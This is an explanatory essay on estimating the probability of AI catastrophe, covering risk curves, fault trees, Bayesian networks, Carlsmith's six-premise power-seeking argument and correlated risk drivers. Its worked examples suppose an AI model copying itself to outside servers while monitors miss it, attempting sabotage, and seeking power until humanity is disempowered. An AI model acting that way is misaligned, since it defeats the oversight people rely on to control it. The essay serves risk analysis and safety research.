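# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe when risks share causes and losses have fat tails

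## What is being estimated, and the terms needed

The probability of AI catastrophe is the chance that advanced AI leads to a very large harm, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that shuts down essential services, or an AI system that escapes human control. Analysts have no record of past cases to calculate it from, so they identify the events that would lead to the harm and estimate how probable each one is and how bad the result would be. This is harder than pricing car insurance for two reasons. First, the events share causes. For example, fast progress in AI can make systems more dangerous and also leave their developers less time to test them. Second, the possible losses range from a few dozen lives to all of humanity, so the average loss depends heavily on outcomes nobody has ever observed.

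The quantity to estimate is the probability that a defined harm occurs within a defined time frame. Paté-Cornell, writing on risk analysis for the Hoover Institution in 2025, describes its simplest form as the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. Many well-known estimates of AI risk omit the harm, the time frame or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several, including two that give no date or death toll. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25% to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization.

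The same paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, conditional on AI coming to outperform humans at every task. Someone who answers 10% and gives the condition itself a 50% chance puts the chance of both at only 5%. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 5% over five years and 53% over seventy-five.

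### How much harm counts

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, sets a threshold near the bottom of the range. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss. The harm must come from a single incident involving a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Ten thousand separate frauds adding up to $5 billion would seem to fall outside the definition. The law specifies no time period or probability. A California State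 Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version gives the threshold as 100 people, so the exact number deserves little weight.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher threshold. It defines catastrophic harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, between late 2025 and late 2030. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and then rate again.

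The alternatives within that definition are far from equivalent. Dividing the money by the deaths gives $100,000 per death in the survey and $20 million per death in the California law. The survey's financial test is therefore much easier to meet than its death test, and an expert picturing a market crash could choose the same category as one picturing a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues concede a similar point in a footnote, suggesting that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Their panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but an unknown part of that probability reflects financial losses rather than deaths.

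Forecasting tournaments use even higher thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, for experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Its catastrophe questions concerned the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is roughly 800 million people, or 16 million times California's threshold of 50.

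One person can give very different answers to these questions without any inconsistency. The way to see this comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the paper behind much of the vocabulary of modern risk analysis. They break the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Take an invented analyst who sees three mutually exclusive AI scenarios over some fixed period: one kills 100 people and has a probability of 10%, one kills 2 million at 2%, and one kills 1 billion at 0.5%. Adding up from the worst gives the *exceedance probability*, the probability that the loss is greater than a stated size:

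- more than 50 deaths: 12.5%
- more than 1 million deaths: 2.5%
- more than 10% of humanity: 0.5%

Plotting these numbers for every size of loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, and they insist that the curve is the risk. They reject the common formula of probability times consequence because it gives the same result for a certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million.

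No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category for everything the analyst has not thought of and give it a probability like any other. The analyst can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much to lower that probability given that nothing in the category has happened yet. A year without such an event is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors of a settled design, because experience with last year's models is little guide to next year's.

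### Chance, ignorance and the betting probability

A fair coin has a 50% probability of landing heads because the toss is random, and no amount of study removes that uncertainty. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and we have no clue which, the probability of heads is also 50%, but this uncertainty comes from our lack of knowledge, and one look at the coin would remove it. This second kind is called *epistemic uncertainty*.

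Most of the uncertainty about AI is of this sort, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes it to the lack of historical data, outsiders' poor access to the models, and training methods that produce systems whose inner workings even their developers cannot fully explain.

An analyst in this position may well have a whole distribution over the probability of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the right figure is 1% and that it is 19%. Asked to bet, she still has one probability, and it is the mean, 10%. A ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $1 to her if the first figure is right and $19 if the second is, so $10 is the only price at which she would be indifferent between buying and selling. (Nobody would enjoy collecting on that ticket, but the same reasoning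 sets the price of insurance or of a safety measure.) Kaplan and Garrick get the result by imagining the trial repeated many times. If φ is the unknown frequency and p(φ) describes how the analyst spreads her belief over its possible values, then the probability for the next trial is

P = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ = E[φ],

where E stands for the mean.

The mean of a set of estimates can be far from the median. If 0.1%, 1% and 20% are equally credible, the median is 1% and the mean is about 7%. An analyst who reports the median as her probability understates the risk by a factor of about seven.

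There are two reasons to keep the distribution. First, it shows how far new evidence could move the estimate. Second, when a catastrophe takes more than one event, the mean probability of each event is not enough to calculate the probability of the catastrophe. For example, the fair coin and the trick coin have the same probability of heads on any single toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is 25% with the fair coin and 50% with the trick coin.

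### Events that combine

A *chain* (a conjunction, in logic) is a set of events that must all happen, such as an AI system attempting sabotage and its monitors missing the attempt. *Alternative routes* (a disjunction) are events any one of which is enough, such as an engineered pandemic or a collapse of the power grid. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a chain is never more probable than its least probable event, and a set of alternative routes is never less probable than its most probable route. In the entry's AI examples, Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares models it as several conditions any of which would be enough. Real disasters combine chains and alternative routes.

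A *common driver* is a condition that changes the probability of several events at once, such as the pace of AI progress. The *marginal probability* of an event is its probability averaged over all states of the drivers. If sabotage has a probability of 19% under fast progress and 1% under slow progress, and the two paces are equally likely, its marginal probability is 10%. *Correlation* measures how much two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, two monitors built from the same model tend to miss the same attacks, so their errors are correlated.

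A distribution has a *fat tail* when its extreme values are probable enough to dominate averages. The *tail index* is the exponent that determines how fast the probability of exceeding a loss falls as the loss grows, and a lower index means a fatter tail. With an index of 0.5, a loss 100 times as large is only 10 times less likely to be exceeded.

Two formulas do much of the work from here on. Write p and q for the uncertain probabilities of two events that form a chain. If the events are independent once the state of the drivers is given, the probability that both happen is the mean of the product, E[pq]. The covariance of p and q is the mean of (p − E[p])(q − E[q]), and multiplying out the brackets gives

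E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p,q).

If the monitors' failure has the same probabilities as the sabotage, 19% under fast progress and 1% under slow, multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 10% × 10% = 1%. But the chain's probability is 3.61% under fast progress and 0.01% under slow, which averages to 1.81%. The difference of 0.81 percentage points is the covariance, and leaving it out would understate the risk by nearly half. With five such links, the marginal probabilities multiply to 1 in 100,000, but the true probability is about twelve times that.

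A small correlation between rare events can nearly double the probability of a chain. In the two-link example, p and q are perfectly correlated, but the correlation between the events themselves, sabotage happening and monitors failing, is only 0.09.

When the same two events are alternative routes to catastrophe, a shared driver lowers the probability that at least one occurs. That probability would be 19% if the events were independent, but it is 18.2% with the shared driver because the bad cases overlap more often. The covariance can also be negative. For example, an alarming near-miss in one area might push developers to tighten safeguards in another, in which case multiplying the marginals overstates the probability of the whole chain. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

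The other formula concerns evidence. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n−1)ρ). Independent sources would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the correlated group is worth

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent sources. This is its *effective number*. For 100 sources correlated at 0.5 it is 100/50.5, or about 2. Ten such sources were already worth 1.8, and no quantity of further ones will ever take the total past 1/ρ, here exactly 2. At a correlation of 0.1 the hundred would be worth about 9. The ρ in question is the correlation between errors, which is hard to observe when nobody knows the true answer, and the formula has nothing to offer against a bias that all the sources share. A panel of 272 experts who have read the same papers, and each other's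 reasons, could be worth anything from a handful of independent judgements to a great many.

### Where the method comes from

These problems are older than AI. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor whom the commission had recruited to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. There were too few meltdowns to estimate the probability by counting them, so Rasmussen proposed to work out the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the plan persuaded Hanauer but also troubled him enough that he asked whether they dared undertake it.

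The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Fierce criticism led the commission to set up an outside review, published as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers judged the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probability for a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, partly because Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards. The team knew of the problem and addressed it in an appendix.

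The commission disavowed the study's executive summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to meltdown risk, and its account of how accidents could happen held up better than its probability estimates. The commission's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the accident with rescuing the study's method.

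Researchers still disagreed about how far to trust such numbers. Kaplan and Garrick argued that sparse data are the reason to use probability, because it expresses how little one knows. Lewis and colleagues accepted subjective probabilities from people with enough expertise, but where data are poor they recommended bounds rather than absolute figures. The data for AI are poorer than they were for reactors. Decision-makers still need the mean, but reporting it without its spread invites the same false confidence as that executive summary did.

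The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define those methods. They held a workshop with 22 experts on the question and report no consensus. They also point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a much better fit for pumps and valves than for a system that people can ask to do almost anything.

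## Breaking a catastrophe into events

Breaking a catastrophe into smaller events lets an analyst use evidence about those events, such as how often monitoring software misses an attack. It also helps two people who disagree about the total probability find out which event they disagree about. But the analyst has to choose the events and decide how they depend on each other, and these choices can change the estimate as much as the events' probabilities do.

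### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

According to Jackson and colleagues, Rasmussen's reactor study was the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram. One of them, the *fault tree*, starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of events that would cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternative routes. In an invented example, the disaster is an AI model getting out of its developer's control. This happens if the model tries to copy itself to outside servers (10%) and the monitors miss the attempt (20%), or if a thief steals the model (3%). If these events are independent, the AND gate gives 10% × 20% = 2%, and the OR gate gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or 4.9%. The analyst can also read off the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough for the disaster. Theft is a cut set by itself here,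 so if security fails to stop a theft, no other safeguard prevents the disaster.

An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. Suppose the model has escaped. The developer has a 70% chance of noticing within a day. It has a 90% chance of shutting the copy down if it notices and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding the results for the paths where the copy stays loose, gives 28%. The probability of an uncontained escape is therefore 4.9% × 28%, or about 1.4%. The probabilities at each fork can depend on what came before it. But each yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths, so ten questions make 1,024.

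A *Bayesian network* is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a variable to one that it directly influences. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose the developer's security is equally likely to be lax or strict. If it is lax, the monitors have a 35% probability of missing an attempt, and the probability of theft is 5%. If it is strict, these figures are 5% and 1%. The averages are still 20% and 3%, as in the fault tree, but now learning of a theft raises the probability of lax security from 50% to 83%, and the probability that the monitors would miss an attempt from 20% to 30%.

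The tables are the weak point, because they grow exponentially with the number of influences. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. For AI, experts would have to estimate nearly all of these probabilities, and no expert has a separate opinion about each of 1,024 combinations of influences.

Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, because their arrows can't form loops. AI risk involves many feedback loops. A serious incident might lead to regulation that makes the next incident less likely, and one company's early release might push its rivals to release early too. An analyst can get round this by copying the whole network for each year and running arrows from one year to the next, but then the inputs multiply again. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin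 (2025) recommends traditional techniques where the path to harm is direct, as with a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon. For paths with feedback, he suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers unsafe interactions between the parts of a system as well as broken parts. It is good at finding hazards but doesn't produce a probability.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic problem with using fault trees for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided this way. It may also fail in ways that nobody included in the fault tree.

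### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known breakdown of AI catastrophe, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is a single chain of premises. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

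| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
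| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is least sure about the third premise. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many of the systems that don't. He puts the fourth premise at 65% because, if the first three hold, people are building dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to use, though smaller accidents might still frighten the world into acting in time. He gives the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control.

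A reader who thinks APS systems are now certain to arrive by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%. If the other probabilities stay the same, the overall probability rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. But at least one of them should probably change too, since an earlier arrival would leave less time to make the systems safe.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Small changes are enough to double the product. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives just over 10%, and few people could justify choosing 40% over 46%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

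Other people's numbers vary far more. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. Of the twelve whose figures it published, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares gave the highest, more than 77%, which is nearly four million times as high. Most of them agreed fairly well on the incentives to build APS systems, with eight of the eleven who answered that question giving between 50% and 80%. They split over whether safe systems would be much harder to build (Thorstad gave 0.1% and Daniel Kokotajlo 75%) and whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment (Thorstad gave 0.5% and Kokotajlo 95%). No method of averaging resolves these disagreements, but comparing the answers to each question narrows down what to argue about.

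Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and he later moved to about 4%. This gives Carlsmith's estimate only limited support because Shah used the same list of events, and anything wrong with the list would affect both totals.

The typical estimate depends on how one combines the reviewers' answers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article by the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. Multiplying the median answers to each premise gives about 9%, but the median of the reviewers' own totals is below 3%. A reviewer can give typical answers to five premises and still end up with a tiny total because of a very low answer to the sixth.

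### Whether long chains push the estimate down

Carlsmith warns that his own method can lead to an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People asked about a late step have to imagine that all the earlier ones have happened. They tend not to do this fully, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are.

Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities can produce a large error. Suppose each of three steps has an 80% probability if developers are careless and a 20% probability if they are careful, and both are equally likely. Each step on its own has a 50% probability, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the developers are probably careless, so the probability of the second rises to 68%. If the first two happen, the probability of the third rises to 76%. The correct product is 26%, about twice as much.

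Carlsmith tries to adjust for the dependence between his premises. He says the fourth becomes much more likely once the second and third are true, and that by the time the fifth comes up "things are looking dire". He gives the fourth and fifth premises probabilities of 65% and 40%, but nobody can check whether those are high enough.

Another bias comes from the number of steps. Someone who won't go above 80% on any step can't give a six-premise argument for catastrophe more than 26%, however convincing she finds it. If she applies the same limit to six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, she gives survival at most 26% and catastrophe at least 74%.

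Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe, which comes to 4.6%. He also restated the argument in terms of things going well. The totals barely changed, but this is a weak test because he had grown used to his six premises and deliberately kept the versions consistent. A stronger test would ask people who had never seen the six-premise version to assign probabilities to the three-premise one.

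He also replies to the objection itself, arguing that guessing the total directly, or squeezing the argument into very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. He adds that some outcomes do need many conditions, and that a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. This seems right, and it suggests both estimating the total directly and multiplying the premises. Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Because he gave both numbers, readers can ask whether he thought his answers were too low when multiplied together or saw routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

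### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith accepts that his chain omits some routes to catastrophe. Someone might deploy a dangerous system even though it doesn't look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity, and a system that falls short of his definition might still seize power. He calls the chain's result a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. This is right only if the numbers in the chain aren't too high. His total also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as a dictator using AI to entrench himself. One reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look small by moving part of it into another category. The reviewer Eli Lifland put the six-premise catastrophe at 30% and any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at 35–40%.

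Soares has a more basic objection. He thinks catastrophe happens by default and survival is the outcome that requires a chain of events. Many groups are trying to build very powerful AI, a mistake by any one of them could be fatal, and preventing every such mistake would take a lot of things going right. The MTAIR article also sets out the opposing view, that humanity has never got through a danger by meeting a complete list of conditions for security. It has muddled through, and a model that includes only survival by meeting every condition leaves that possibility out. The article doesn't settle the question and recommends being uncertain about the model's structure too. Both sides can write their beliefs as a chain with correct arithmetic, so the diagram can't resolve their disagreement about what happens if nobody does anything in particular.

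*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses an event tree to try to cover all the routes to catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in every area. The tree branches on how intensely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether there is one dominant system or several, and whether the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. Competition affects the probabilities at the later branches. For example, given that a catastrophe happens, the probability of rapid improvement is 50% under intense competition and 30% under mild competition.

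The essay estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance by other routes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI made more likely. A model that covered only loss of control would therefore leave out about half of the estimated risk.

The even split is more interesting than the total, which depends on a simplifying assumption. The essay takes a 17% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 from forecasts on the website Metaculus and divides it by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get 26%. This assumes that every such catastrophe happens in a world where AGI had arrived by 2070. If some would follow a later arrival, the 26% is too high, and so are the totals for both kinds of existential catastrophe.

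### Adding time to the chain

Carlsmith's premises give the probability that each event happens by 2070, but not when it happens. They also leave out the possibility that someone finds a reliable way to make AI safe after dangerous systems exist but before they cause a catastrophe. Another entry in the same contest remodeled the chain as a race between an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a solution to the alignment problem and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. Whichever comes first prevents the others. The essay kept most of Carlsmith's structure but took its numbers from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, and it assumed that AI of the relevant kind arrives before 2070. Adding the race lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

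The difference comes from using the whole spread of dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. Comparing only the medians therefore always puts the solution three to six years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come first, and a simulation that draws different dates on each run includes those cases.

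The size of the drop is not very reliable. In the model, a solution arrives all at once and cuts the risk of losing control to zero, which is optimistic. Some of the 3.1 percentage points shifted to nuclear war, totalitarianism and other disasters that happened first, so the total risk fell by less than that. The author also considered the survey flawed. The essay is better evidence that a model's structure matters, because it lowered the estimate by nearly a third without changing anyone's opinion about how dangerous AI is.

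### How many inputs a model can support

Models of AI catastrophe differ considerably in how much they quantify. Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) set out the major routes to disaster. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for the kind of risk assessment used for nuclear reactors, but without precise probabilities. Their assessors trace how a system's capabilities and knowledge could each lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to what would enable them. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each choice. The MTAIR project turned Carlsmith's chain into interactive software with about 150 elements. Users can enter their own probabilities and choose how much weight to give the reviewers or broader arguments, such as comparisons with past technologies.

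Jackson and other co-authors earlier proposed a Bayesian network for deciding when an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes both defences and attackers' capabilities, so a regulator can see how a new safeguard would change the probability of crossing the threshold. SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, instead models cyberattacks step by step.

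In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues argue for keeping the number of inputs small. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. Most current models avoid estimating these correlations by assuming that the inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

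Each probability in Carlsmith's chain already takes the earlier premises into account, so multiplying them is exact however the events depend on each other. But the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities themselves, and her mistakes are likely to run in the same direction. If she has underestimated how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, her figures for the third, fourth and fifth premises are probably all too low. The MTAIR model puts a spread around each of the six figures and treats the spreads as independent, although the project's article says they probably aren't. The covariance formula given earlier shows that ignoring a positive correlation makes the average result too low.

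Adding the correlations to the model is hard because they are uncertain too. Jackson and colleagues warn that this extra uncertainty can outweigh the benefit, and some workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worth building with so little data. Merging events leaves fewer correlations to estimate, since Carlsmith's six premises have 15 pairs and his three-premise version has 3, but each merged premise is harder to judge. The analyst can also reduce the number of estimates by modeling why the inputs are correlated. If one common cause, such as the general capability of AI systems, accounts for the correlations among ten inputs, the analyst needs only ten numbers for how strongly each input responds to it, and can calculate all 45 correlations from those.

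## Modelling drivers shared by several risks

An analyst who replaces dozens of correlations with one common driver has to name the driver and work out how it affects each risk. The main candidates for AI are the pace of progress, competition between developers, the training methods they share, and the quality of the government response. Most of these can make one kind of catastrophe more likely and another less likely, so an analyst who simply divides the future into good and bad worlds can set up the model incorrectly.

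### Which way each driver pushes

Fast progress gives attackers better tools and leaves developers less time to test their systems, but it can also help defenders. Touzet and colleagues give the example of AI advances that enable more sophisticated cyberattacks and also improve the tools for stopping them. The number of attempted attacks might then rise while the share that succeed falls, so the analyst has to estimate both to know whether fast progress makes a disastrous attack more likely.

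Competition pushes developers to release systems early. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down to make its models safer bears the burden itself, while everyone benefits. Accidents and misuse are therefore more likely when competition is intense. But a close race makes it harder for any one company to get far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else, so competition may well lower the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power.

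A capable government can similarly lower some risks and raise others. It can force developers to test their models properly, but the powers it needs for this, such as access to the most advanced systems and a say over who may use them, would also help a government that wanted to stay in office indefinitely.

If every developer trains its models in much the same way, a flaw that one company's tests miss will probably get past the others' tests too. This makes it more likely that many models have the flaw at once, even if the flaw is no more likely in any particular model. Relying on a few models for everything has a similar effect. As Saeri and colleagues note, a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development.

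### Averaging over the states of a driver

Once the analyst has chosen a driver, she lists its possible states and gives each one a probability. She then estimates the probability of every event in each state, combines the events within each state as if they were independent, and averages the results. If C is the catastrophe and s is a state of the driver,

P(C) = Σ P(s) × P(C | s).

This works if, once the analyst knows the state, learning that one event has happened doesn't change the probabilities she gives the others. If it does, she has left out a driver.

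The estimates also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a route to catastrophe a 10% probability overall and the bad state of the world a 20% probability. The route's probability in the bad state can't be more than 50%, because 20% × 50% already accounts for the whole 10%. If she says 42%, the bad state contributes 8.4 percentage points. The remaining 1.6 points have to come from the good state, which has an 80% probability, so the route's probability there must be 2%.

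Take a chain of six steps, each with a marginal probability of 50%. If the steps are independent, the chain has a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose that each step has a probability of 20% in a good world and 80% in an equally likely bad one. The marginal probabilities are still 50%, but the chain's probability is (0.2⁶ + 0.8⁶)/2, or 13.1%, which is more than eight times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the bad world. The result depends heavily on how strong the driver is:

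| Probability of each step in the good and bad worlds | Correlation between any two steps | Probability of all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| 30% and 70% | 0.16 | 5.9% |
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 13.1% |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 26.6% |

Even a correlation of 0.04, which would be very hard to detect, raises the chain's probability by more than half. This correction applies only to marginal probabilities. Using it on Carlsmith's conditional figures would count the same dependence twice.

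With more than one driver, the analyst averages over every combination of their states. The drivers may themselves be correlated. Saeri and colleagues worry that companies under competitive pressure have a reason to lobby for weaker regulation, so developers and governments could become less careful together.

Suppose developers release a dangerous model with a probability of 40% under intense competition and 10% under mild competition. Regulators fail to stop it with a probability of 60% if they are weak and 20% if they are strong. Competition is equally likely to be intense or mild, and regulators are equally likely to be weak or strong. If the two drivers are independent, the probability of a dangerous release that nobody stops is the product of the two average probabilities, 25% × 40%, or 10%. If regulators are weak in 80% of cases with intense competition and strong in 80% of cases with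 mild competition, that probability rises to 11.8%.

Four two-state drivers have sixteen combinations, so eighteen risks would need 288 conditional probabilities. It makes sense to start with the driver that seems to affect the most risks and add another only if it changes the estimate.

### Why alternative routes go the other way

Now suppose there are three alternative routes to catastrophe. As before, each has a probability of 42% in a bad world and 2% in a good one, and the bad world has a probability of 20%, so each route has a marginal probability of 10%.

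| Number of catastrophes | Independent routes | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The driver lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe and raises the probability of several. Both columns add up to 30% because that sum is the expected number of catastrophes, 0.3, which doesn't change when the marginal probabilities stay the same. The driver concentrates the same expected number of catastrophes in fewer futures. This makes a chain more likely, since all its events must happen in the same future. It makes "at least one" less likely because more of the catastrophes happen in futures that already have another.

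The two effects are the same. Humanity must avoid all three routes to avoid catastrophe, just as all six steps must occur for the six-step chain to be completed. In both cases the driver raises the probability that every condition is met. For avoiding all three routes, it raises that probability from 72.9% to 79.2%.

Shared drivers can make matters worse even when they lower the probability of at least one catastrophe, because they make catastrophes more likely to occur together. A country that could cope with either a pandemic or a long power cut might not cope with both. The first catastrophe is also evidence that the world is in its bad state, so the probability for each of the other routes rises to 36%. It would stay at 10% if the routes were independent.

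A driver that pushes two risks in opposite directions reverses these results. Suppose intense competition makes a fatal accident 18% likely and a seizure of power 2% likely, and mild competition swaps these probabilities. If the two levels of competition are equally likely, each risk has a marginal probability of 10%, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 19.6%. It would be 19% if the risks were independent, and 18.4% if both were 18% likely under intense competition and 2% likely under mild competition. The differences are small here, but an analyst who gets a driver's direction wrong will raise her estimate when she should lower it, or lower it when she should raise it.

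### Adding up the MIT survey

The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. Their panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe within five years. If each probability were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Using the panel's figures for the five risks it considered most severe, which run from 12.8% to 21.5%, and keeping the other 13 at 10% raises this to 91%. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts expect a catastrophe. The survey didn't ask the experts about the joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

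If each of the eighteen catastrophes had a probability of exactly 10%, the probability of at least one could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how they are correlated. It would be 10% if they always happened together. It could reach 100% if they overlapped little enough, because the eighteen probabilities add up to 180%. With the panel's own estimates, the lower limit is 21.5%, which is its figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

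The driver from the three-route example lowers the probability of at least one of the eighteen catastrophes from 85% to 44%. That probability is 30% in the good world, but in the bad world at least one catastrophe is practically certain.

The survey offers some evidence about one real driver, which is how much organizations and governments do to reduce the risks. The figures above assume that they carry on as usual, but the experts also rated each risk on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. With those efforts, all 24 risks were rated less severe. The probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The efforts lower all the risks together, as a common driver should, but they account for very little correlation. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the probability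 of both catastrophes is 2.98%, compared with 2.76% if the risks are independent. A driver has to do much more than halve the risks to bring 85% down to 44%. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so different experts may have pictured different policies.

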